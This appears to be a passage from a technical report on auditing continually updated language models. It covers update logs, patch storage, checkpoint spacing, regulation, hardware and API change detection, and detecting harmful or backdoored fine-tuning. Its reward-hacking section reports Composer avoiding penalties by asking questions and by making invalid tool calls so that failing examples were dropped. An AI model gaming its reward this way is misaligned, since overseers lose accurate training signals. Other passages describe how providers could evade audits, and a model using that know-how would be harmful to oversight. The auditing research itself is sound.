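Composer, Cursor's coding agent, goes through a similar cycle with full-parameter training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, and tests the result before release. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

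Weights change even more often within a training run. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor sent new weights to the machines that generate text after every step of Composer 2's training. The model has about a trillion weights, but each set of changes compressed to a few gigabytes. Users never see most of these versions, but a log that counts each training step as an update has to include them.

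Test-time training, a research technique, could produce even more updates. Some of the model's weights change while it reads a text, which lets it use earlier passages without keeping them all in memory. If such a model updated itself every 1,000 tokens, a document of 100,000 tokens would cause 100 updates, and each user's copy would be different. The provider wouldn't need to store the updated weights if it could recompute them exactly from the starting weights and the text. But it would then have to keep the text, which might be private.

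The table shows how many updates each interval would produce if it continued for a year. The last column assumes 611-byte records, as in *AuditableLLM*. Miahi and Belilovsky use the 50-second interval in their calculations.

| What counts as an update | Interval | Updates per year | Hash-chain records per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named release | 3 months | 4 | 2.4 KB |
| New version of Composer | 5 hours | 1,752 | 1.1 MB |
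| New version of Tab | 2 hours | 4,380 | 2.7 MB |
| Training step | 50 seconds | 630,720 | 385 MB |

### A year of patches

The hash chain stays small at all of these rates, but the patches add up to terabytes. For a model with 7 billion weights, a 108 MB patch every 50 seconds would take up 68 TB a year. If each new version of Composer needed a 5 GB patch, a year of patches would take up about 8.8 TB, compared with 3.6 petabytes for full BF16 copies. The 5 GB figure is a guess based on the patch size for single training steps, and a release that covered many steps would need a larger patch.

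Sending full copies to an outside archive would also take a long time. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a full trillion-weight checkpoint between two Amazon data-centre regions takes 87.5 minutes. A provider could send one copy in a five-hour cycle, but in a two-hour cycle the transfer would take nearly three-quarters of the time.

By default, PULSE keeps only the latest 100 patches. These would cover just over eight days if the model were updated every two hours, and 83 minutes if it were updated every 50 seconds. The customer in the mortgage example complained after several months, which is longer than either period.

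### How far apart to save full checkpoints

An auditor takes longer to rebuild a version when there are more patches between it and the last full checkpoint. A patch works only on the version it was made from, and Jiang and colleagues point out that an error in one patch carries over into every later version. Frequent full checkpoints shorten the wait and limit how far errors spread, but they take up more space.

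Miahi and Belilovsky give formulas for this trade-off with a 7-billion-weight model. If the provider makes *n* updates and saves a full checkpoint every *k* updates, the storage is

⌈*n*/*k*⌉ × 14 GB + *n* × 108 MB

and the most an auditor has to download to rebuild one version is

14 GB + (*k* − 1) × 108 MB

At 400 megabits per second, downloading the full checkpoint takes 280 seconds. Each patch adds 3.9 seconds, more than half of which is download time. The table applies these figures to a year of updates made every two hours, assuming every patch is 108 MB.

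| Full checkpoint every | Storage for one year | Longest wait for one version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 updates | 6.6 TB | 5.3 minutes |
| 50 updates | 1.7 TB | 7.9 minutes |
| 200 updates | 0.78 TB | 17.6 minutes |
| Only at the start | 0.49 TB | 4.8 hours |

One full checkpoint is as large as about 130 patches, so if the provider saves one every 130 updates, checkpoints and patches take up about equal space. Saving checkpoints less often can at most halve the total storage, while the wait to reconstruct a model version keeps growing.

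The stronger reason to save checkpoints more often than every 200 updates is that patches can be lost or damaged, since an investigator can probably wait 18 minutes. If the first patch after a checkpoint is missing, nobody can rebuild the versions between that checkpoint and the next. With 200 updates between checkpoints, that could be 199 versions, or more than two weeks of the model's history, compared with 49 versions, or about four days, with 50 updates between them.

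NeMo-DCR, which sends new weights to the machines that run a model, uses a kind of patch that could reduce this risk. PULSE records the new value of each changed weight, but for most weights NeMo-DCR records which bits changed. If the last two bits of a weight change from 01 to 10, the record is 11, meaning both bits flipped. Flipping them again restores the old value.

An auditor could replay a log made entirely of such records forward or backward. They could start from the nearest checkpoint before or after the disputed version, so they would apply at most half the patches between two checkpoints. If one patch were missing, they could still rebuild the versions before it from the earlier checkpoint and those after it from the later one.

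In tests where 3% or 5% of the weights changed, NeMo-DCR's patches were also 38–40% smaller when they used mostly bit flips instead of only new values. But applying a bit-flip patch twice undoes it, while writing the same new value twice does no harm, so NeMo-DCR sends new values when it retries a failed update. A log that uses bit flips should include digests of the weights before and after each patch, so that auditors can tell when they have applied a patch to the wrong version.

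An interrupted update can also leave a machine with a mixture of old and new weights that matches no version in the log. NeMo-DCR makes a new version official only after every machine that needs it has confirmed the complete update. A provider should wait for this confirmation before it logs the version as live.

### Fewer checks for each update

Suppose an auditor can run 100 replays a year. If a provider makes four releases a year and counts each as one update, the auditor can check them all, although each replay would be very large. If the provider releases a version every five hours, 100 replays cover 5.7% of the versions. If each training step counts as an update and steps are 50 seconds apart, 100 replays cover 0.016% of the steps, and the auditor would need 31,536 replays to check 5%.

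As with the replayed blocks in AFTUNE, this matters little if the provider falsifies a fixed share of its updates, but the chance of finding a single false update falls as the log grows. The auditor can raise that chance by focusing on versions that reached users or had unusual test results.

Small changes can also add up without any single version failing a test. Cursor tests each new version for significant regressions before releasing it. If a provider compared each version only with the one before it, and each scored 0.1 points lower, the total loss would reach 10 points after 100 versions. At one version every five hours, that would take about three weeks. Each record should therefore also include a comparison with a fixed older version.

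Jackson and colleagues describe a gradual change of this kind. Composer's reward depended partly on its edits, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less often, and changed the reward. To understand such a change later, an investigator would need to know which reward rule applied to each update.

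The log should also show which data the provider left out. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (such as a faulty request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make these calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. A log of only the examples used in training would not have revealed the cause of this behavior.

Frequent updates make it harder to trace harm to a version even with a complete log. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant, NoteAssist, that drafts doctors' notes and may have contributed to delayed follow-up care. Suppose a hospital finds 60 delays over 90 days, during which the provider released a new version every five hours. Most of the 432 versions would have no delays, so the hospital couldn't identify a faulty one by counting incidents. It would have to compare longer periods,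 such as the weeks before and after a change to the reward rule.

### When one chain becomes several branches

A simple hash chain works only when each version comes from a single earlier version. This isn't the case when several machines train separate copies of a model and then combine them. Miahi and Belilovsky built such a system, PULSELoCo, and tested it with four trainers. All four started from the same shared version, and in most tests each took eight steps on its own before sending in the changes to its weights. The system averaged these changes to produce the next shared version, so 32 separate steps led to one new version.

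Each trainer sends only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 value, which were 3.6–5.2% of the total in these tests. It saves the rest and adds them to its changes in the next round. The saved changes affect later versions, so an auditor replaying a round needs them too.

For each round, a log could hold one record per trainer and one merge record. A trainer's record would contain the digest of the shared starting version, a list of the trainer's batches and settings, and digests of its final weights and leftovers. The merge record would contain the digests of all four trainers' records and of the new shared version. An auditor could then replay one trainer's steps without repeating the work of the other three.

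In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some machines keep generating text while others train, so a batch may contain text from model versions several steps old. This adds more links between updates. If the delay can reach eight steps, update 500 may depend on text from eight or more earlier versions. Composer 2's training system labels saved text with the version that produced it, and the log should include these labels.

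To replay Composer 2's training, an auditor would also need to know which parts of the model had processed each token. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, and small numerical differences between text generation and training can send the same token to different experts. The trainer therefore reuses most of the expert choices made during generation. Cursor can also install new code on individual processes without stopping the run, so the log needs to record the code version for each update, not only at the start.

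Separate versions for different customers would multiply the number of updates. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If a provider kept separate versions for 200 customers and updated each one every five hours, it would make 350,400 updates a year. Each customer's branch should begin with the digest of the shared version it came from. The provider could put the latest digests of all 200 branches under one Merkle root and deposit only the root with an outsider. A customer could check its own branch with eight other digests, without seeing anyone else's updates.

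Even without separate branches, different users may receive different versions at the same time. Cursor tested its improvements to Composer 1.5 this way. The time of a conversation then doesn't show which version answered, so the provider has to record a version identifier with every answer.

### Grouping updates under one root

A provider can keep its main chain short by grouping updates. Suppose it takes a training step every 50 seconds and releases a version every five hours. For each release, it can build a Merkle tree from the 360 step records and put only the root and a digest of the released weights in the main chain. The chain then grows by 1,752 records a year instead of 630,720. To show that a step belongs to a group, the provider needs to disclose only that step's record and up to nine digests from the tree. It should deposit the root with an outsider before the release.

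Grouping loses no information if the provider keeps all the step records, and 360 of them take up only about 220 KB. The patches and training states for those steps are much larger, so a provider may want to save space by keeping the weights only from the beginning and end of each group. At the rates of change Miahi and Belilovsky measured, one patch for 32 steps would have less than a tenth as many entries as 32 separate patches.

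The combined patch shows only the overall change. If a weight rises from 0.30 to 0.35 at step 100 and returns to 0.30 at step 200, the patch omits both changes. The provider could likewise add a behaviour at one step and remove it at a later one without the patch showing it. This may not matter if nobody used the versions in between. But if one of them generated text for later training, it may have influenced the released model.

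Without the states in between, an auditor would also have to replay the whole group and couldn't tell from a mismatch at the end which step had gone wrong. If the provider had deleted the step records too, nobody could replay the steps or check what the root represented.

The best compromise is probably to permanently keep every step record and a patch for every version that users could have reached. The provider can delete the remaining patches and states once an auditor has had the chance to sample the group.

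### The legal unit of change

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US rules on planned changes to medical devices require a record of each weight change. They use larger units, such as an event while the system is running or a change to the system as a whole.

Article 12 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Ojewale and colleagues explain that it calls for automatic logs that let regulators check whether a system operated as intended. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, these logs will have to cover events that help identify risks or possible "substantial modifications". A weight update could be such an event, but the article does not require a separate entry for every update or training step.

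Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider didn't plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. A single unplanned update could therefore require a new assessment even if 1,752 planned updates a year would not.

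A provider that relies on this exemption may have to show that its updates stayed within the plan. A log of each version and its test results would be useful evidence, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the provider to keep digests of the weights.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, which include most large language models, a company that modifies another provider's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The guidelines treat further training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. That provider has to keep its technical documentation up to date, but this documentation describes the model and its training and doesn't log every update.

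The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. According to guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The plan can also cover branches, such as different versions at different hospitals. Manufacturers have to document the changes under their quality systems, but they document planned modifications to the device, each of which may involve many thousands of training steps.

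The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose records training runs, released checkpoints and deployments, so it is closer to these legal units than *AuditableLLM* is. A provider could meet these rules without recording the individual steps in a five-hour training session. Customers or regulators who want that detail would have to require it in a contract, a technical standard or a new rule, and state how much training counts as one update.

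## Whether the log is complete and true

A provider could log every update at an agreed size, keep the chain intact and be able to replay any step exactly, but still serve customers a different model or train another copy that it never logs. Neither would be detectable from the log alone, so the evidence has to come from outside it.

### What the final weights leave open

An auditor who has only the finished model can't establish which data the provider used, because different training histories can lead to the same weights. For example, a single weight that starts at 0 and ends at 47 may have had updates of 12, 30 and 5, or of 20 and 27. With billions of weights, two honest runs on different data would practically never end at the same point, but a provider that already has the final weights can try to work backwards to a false history that leads to them.

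Intermediate checkpoints narrow down what training could have taken place, though not always enough. Choi and colleagues cite later papers that found an auditor could accept a *Proof-of-Learning* record for training the provider had not done. Their remedy is to derive the random seed from the data, which assigns each example to a particular stretch of the run. The auditor can test only whether an example was used in its assigned stretch, so the provider must save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data. Choi and colleagues do not prove that their tests are secure, and they leave open whether a provider could hide a change by misreporting a setting such as the learning rate.

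### Digests held by outsiders

The simplest external anchor is a trusted timestamp. The provider sends a digest of the record to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time. If the service is honest and its signing key is safe, the signature shows that the record existed by then. It doesn't show when the training took place or whether the record is true. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds the sensible condition that the timestamp must be older than any challenge to the decision. For the bank's chatbot, the timestamp must be older than the customer's complaint.

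Anyone can check a public append-only log for deleted or altered records. The usual model is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Each log's operator publishes the root of a Merkle tree and, whenever the tree grows, can prove that it still contains the old records unchanged. Suppose the log has four records under the root R₄ and then gains two more, whose combined digest is D. The new root is H(R₄ ‖ D). An auditor who kept R₄ asks for D, computes the hash and compares it with the published root. If the operator had altered record 3, the two would not match.

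As with a hash chain, outsiders have to keep the old roots. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar log for software connected to language models, and its guarantee depends on this. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) puts the root on a blockchain so that no single operator can secretly replace it. The blockchain entry stays the same size however many events it covers, but the stored records grow with every event. The auditor has to trust the blockchain's participants as a group, and still needs the provider to keep the records and hand them over.

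Anchors can reveal later alterations to a log, but they can't show that it was complete and true when written. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) describes a chain for models that keep adapting, in which each digest covers the model's complete weights and the previous digest. It concludes that an outside validator need only verify the newest digest to certify the whole history, but a chain with a missing update or false weights also ends in a valid digest.

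*Atlas* (2025) uses a small program in the training system to capture changes in the weights, hyperparameters and configuration, sign them, and submit them to an append-only Merkle log. An auditor no longer depends on someone writing up each update afterwards, but has to trust a program that runs on the provider's machines. The log also misses any training done on a machine without the program.

Developers who publish their weights can also sign each version. The Sigstore project makes open-source signing tools, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how to sign models with them. The training software obtains a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model and is tied to the identity of a developer or an automated job. The signature and the certificate then go into a public log, where a company can notice if a rogue employee has signed an unapproved model in its name.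 Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how users can check that a model they download is exactly the one its creators signed.

According to Sigstore's *Security model*, users of these signatures have to trust Sigstore's own keys, which they need to check both the certificates and the log entries. They also have to trust whoever did the training. Google (2025) states that the guarantee assumes uncompromised training infrastructure. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that a Sigstore signature covers the model file at rest, but not the origin of the training data or the answers that a remote service gives.

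### Commitments made before sampling

Spot checks work only if the provider can't predict which steps the auditor will sample. Otherwise, the provider could prepare just those steps properly and falsify the others. In the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor therefore freezes the part of the log being checked before revealing the random seed that selects the samples. This seed must be separate from the training seed, and the auditor needs a good source of random numbers and staff who don't leak them.

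Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware log the provider's commitment to its data and settings. The evidence that the commitment came before the weights would then come from the chip rather than from the provider's word. Neither the chip's log nor the provider's word covers training outside the commitment.

### Watching the machines

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose recording the traffic between machines as outside evidence that the logged training took place. In the stronger version, an auditor installs a passive network device that copies the traffic and hashes it into a Merkle tree. The auditor later picks a step, and the provider must replay it and reproduce the same traffic. In the weaker version, the provider's own programmable network cards compute the hashes and prove which firmware they ran.

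The stronger version relies on a physical device that the auditor owns. The weaker one would let the provider use equipment already on the market, but the auditor would have to trust the maker of the cards and everyone who handled them on the way to the data centre. Neither version can detect traffic inside a machine. In its tests, the group trained a 7-billion-weight model on eight processors, which fit in one server, so a provider could fine-tune a model of that size without producing any network traffic to record. The plan also needs a recording device that keeps up with the network and a fixed rule for matching network data to parts of the model, both of which the group lists as open problems.

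Shavit's chip snapshots could reveal training that is missing from the log. If a chip has saved a digest of weights that the provider can't match to any logged run, the provider must explain where those weights came from. The chip can store the digest until an inspector reads it, or it can sign the digest, send it to a server that the auditor trusts, and stay idle until the server confirms receipt. When inspectors check chips for tampering, they also confirm that the registered owner still has them.

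Inspectors need fewer visits to catch a larger run because it leaves more snapshots. Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching an undeclared run within 30 days of its end. The table shows the results for an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, each of which saves a snapshot every ten days on average.

| Training run | Compute in H100-days | Chip inspections per year |
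|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 29,600 | 2,980 |
| Projected 280-billion-weight model | 115,000 | 771 |
| Projected trillion-weight model | 1.47 million | 60 |

An update to a finished model is usually far smaller than any of these. If a provider used 1,000 of the chips for five hours on an undeclared update, only about 21 of those chips would save a snapshot. Inspectors would need to examine more than 10,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding one of those 21.

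Shavit accepts that the system can't cover small-scale training. The system also has to exempt some chips, because no one can reliably distinguish model training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. For the chips it does cover, the auditor must trust both the chipmaker, which writes the logging firmware, and the registry of who owns which chip. Shavit encourages companies to publish digests of their training transcripts, but acknowledges that this wouldn't prove they had trained nothing else.

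### Linking the log to the model in use

Customers have more reason to care about which model answers them than about secret copies. They can't hash the weights of a remote service, but a trusted execution environment can do it for them. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected software hashes the weights, including any adapter, when it starts, and signs the digest. The signature also covers a random value from the customer, so the provider can't reuse an old signature. The customer then compares the digest with the expected one. Another signed statement links the answer to the digest, the customer's input and the system prompt.

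For a model that keeps learning, the expected digest is the one in the latest log record. This design computes the digest only once, at startup, and reuses it for every answer. A provider that updated the weights while the service was running would have to recompute the digest, or its statements would still contain the old one.

The customer must trust the processor's manufacturer, whose certificates authenticate the signature, and must assume that nobody has broken into the hardware. A valid statement about one answer doesn't cover requests that the provider handled elsewhere or show how the weights were produced.

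Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that go beyond what a device can process. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. Apple records each software release in an append-only log. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download the releases and verify that the log is consistent.

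Apple's promise is about software, but a provider could apply the same rule to weights. The customer's program would connect only to servers whose weights match a record in the public log, so an unlogged version couldn't answer anyone using the program. This is the most direct way to make a log complete for the versions customers use. It wouldn't cover versions the provider used only internally, for example to generate training text.

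### Watching for changes through an API

Few customers have access to such a system. Most see only the provider's API, through which their software sends requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) show in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that API access can be enough to detect a change to the model. Some services return log probabilities with each answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, and they can shift when the weights change, even if the text stays the same. They also vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding.

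The auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, and does this repeatedly in two periods. For each of the *n* tokens that appear among the likeliest, the auditor averages the log probability over each period, giving *a* for the first and *b* for the second. The test score is the average size of the gap:

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*aₙ* − *bₙ*|) / *n*

Suppose two tokens averaged −0.20 and −1.80 in the first period and −0.25 and −1.70 in the second. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so *S*, their average, is 0.075. To judge whether that is large, the auditor pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recomputes *S* each time. If only 1% of the random splits give a score at least as high, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the periods.

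With a 1% threshold, an auditor who ran the test every hour for a year would still get about 88 false alarms from a model that never changed.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the test can detect. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, training either every weight or only LoRA adapters. In others they deleted some weights or added random noise. They compared each version with its original 1,000 times, using ten responses from each model per comparison.

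| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard test | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

AUC is the chance that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself, so guessing gives 0.5. With an AUC of 0.915, about 8.5% of such pairs are ranked in the wrong order. The rates of false alarms and missed changes depend on where the auditor sets the threshold, so they can't be read from the AUC alone. The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, so the new method's advantage in accuracy is less certain than its advantage in cost.

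The test could detect a single step of full-parameter fine-tuning, but all three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA training. In a model with half a billion weights, one LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one full-parameter step. Chauvin and colleagues used the same learning rate for both, but Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the full-parameter rate. The LoRA adapters that providers train in practice may therefore be easier to detect than the ones tested.

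The group also queried 189 real API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Because they couldn't confirm changes, they used a much stricter rule than in the benchmark and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

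An alarm doesn't identify its cause, because new weights, a new system prompt, different processors and a software upgrade can all shift the log probabilities. If a provider has promised to keep a model fixed, the customer can at least ask for an explanation. But a provider that updates its model every five hours has made no such promise, and alarms become routine.

The auditor then has to compare the times of the alarms with those of the logged updates. In the field study, each comparison covered two consecutive 24-hour periods, which would include nine or ten versions of such a model. Collecting ten responses from every version would cost very little and show more precisely when a change happened. An alarm between two logged updates would be suspicious, but if the provider made an unlogged change together with a logged update, the change would look like part of that update.

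A dishonest provider could also recognise the test queries and answer them from an old copy of the model, although Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere. Their method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. The group's later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), avoids this requirement by using prompts on which a model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. A slight change in the weights can change which token is more likely, so the auditor needs to watch only which one comes back.

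### Reading the purpose of an update from its delta

An auditor who has the weights can also check whether an update fits its description in the log. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called TRACE, which uses the delta to estimate how strongly supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught a model to comply with harmful requests. The auditor needs neither the training data nor any answers from the model.

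The auditor first trains reference models from the same base model. Some learn only to comply with harmful requests, some only to refuse them, and some only ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. The auditor averages the deltas within each group, then combines the averages for refusals and ordinary tasks, with equal weight, into one harmless reference. Next, the auditor finds the mixture of the two references that comes closest to the unknown delta:

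Δ ≈ *c* × (harmful reference) + *n* × (harmless reference)

Neither *c* nor *n* may be negative. The score is *c*/(*c* + *n*), so if the best fit has *c* = 0.3 and *n* = 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of harmful examples in the training data, but doesn't equal it.

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on 760 fine-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The harmful share of the training data ranged from 0% to 100%. TRACE's scores ranked the versions almost exactly by harmful share, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 (1 would be a perfect ordering). To check whether TRACE was only detecting harmful prompts, they trained pairs of models on identical prompts, using answers that complied for one model and refusals for the other. TRACE separated the two kinds of model with an AUC of 0.988.

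TRACE also worked on data unlike those in the references, with an AUC of 0.9998. Its AUC was, oddly, lower (0.911) on data from the same sources as the references. It distinguished models trained on data with 5% harmful examples from harmless models with an AUC of 0.995.

The method also works when the unknown updates are full-parameter. The rank correlations were between 0.940 and 0.991 with full-parameter references, and at least 0.916 with LoRA adapters as references, so an auditor could save money by training only adapters as references.

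TRACE did poorly on backdoored models, which were trained to give toxic answers only when a prompt contained a particular trigger word. With the original references, the AUC was 0.232, which is worse than guessing. Adding references made from similar backdoors raised it to 0.721. An auditor can therefore look for the kinds of harm they have thought to train references for, but a clean score doesn't rule out other kinds.

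An auditor needs the deltas themselves for this, such as sparse patches or adapter files, so a log that holds only digests isn't enough. If the provider publishes its weights, the auditor can also compute the delta between two releases without the log, and may find signs of harmful training that the provider never recorded. The auditor has to trust the base model and the references, but not the provider's account of the update.

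The evidence covers only supervised fine-tuning, in controlled mixtures, on models with up to 32 billion weights. Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and training in several stages to later work, though a continually learning model may go through both. Each round also starts from a new base, and their tests don't show whether references made for the first base still work after many rounds. If the references stop working, the auditor would have to train new ones. Four to eight references for each of the three kinds of training were enough in the tests, so replacing them every round would take 12 to 24 short training runs each time.
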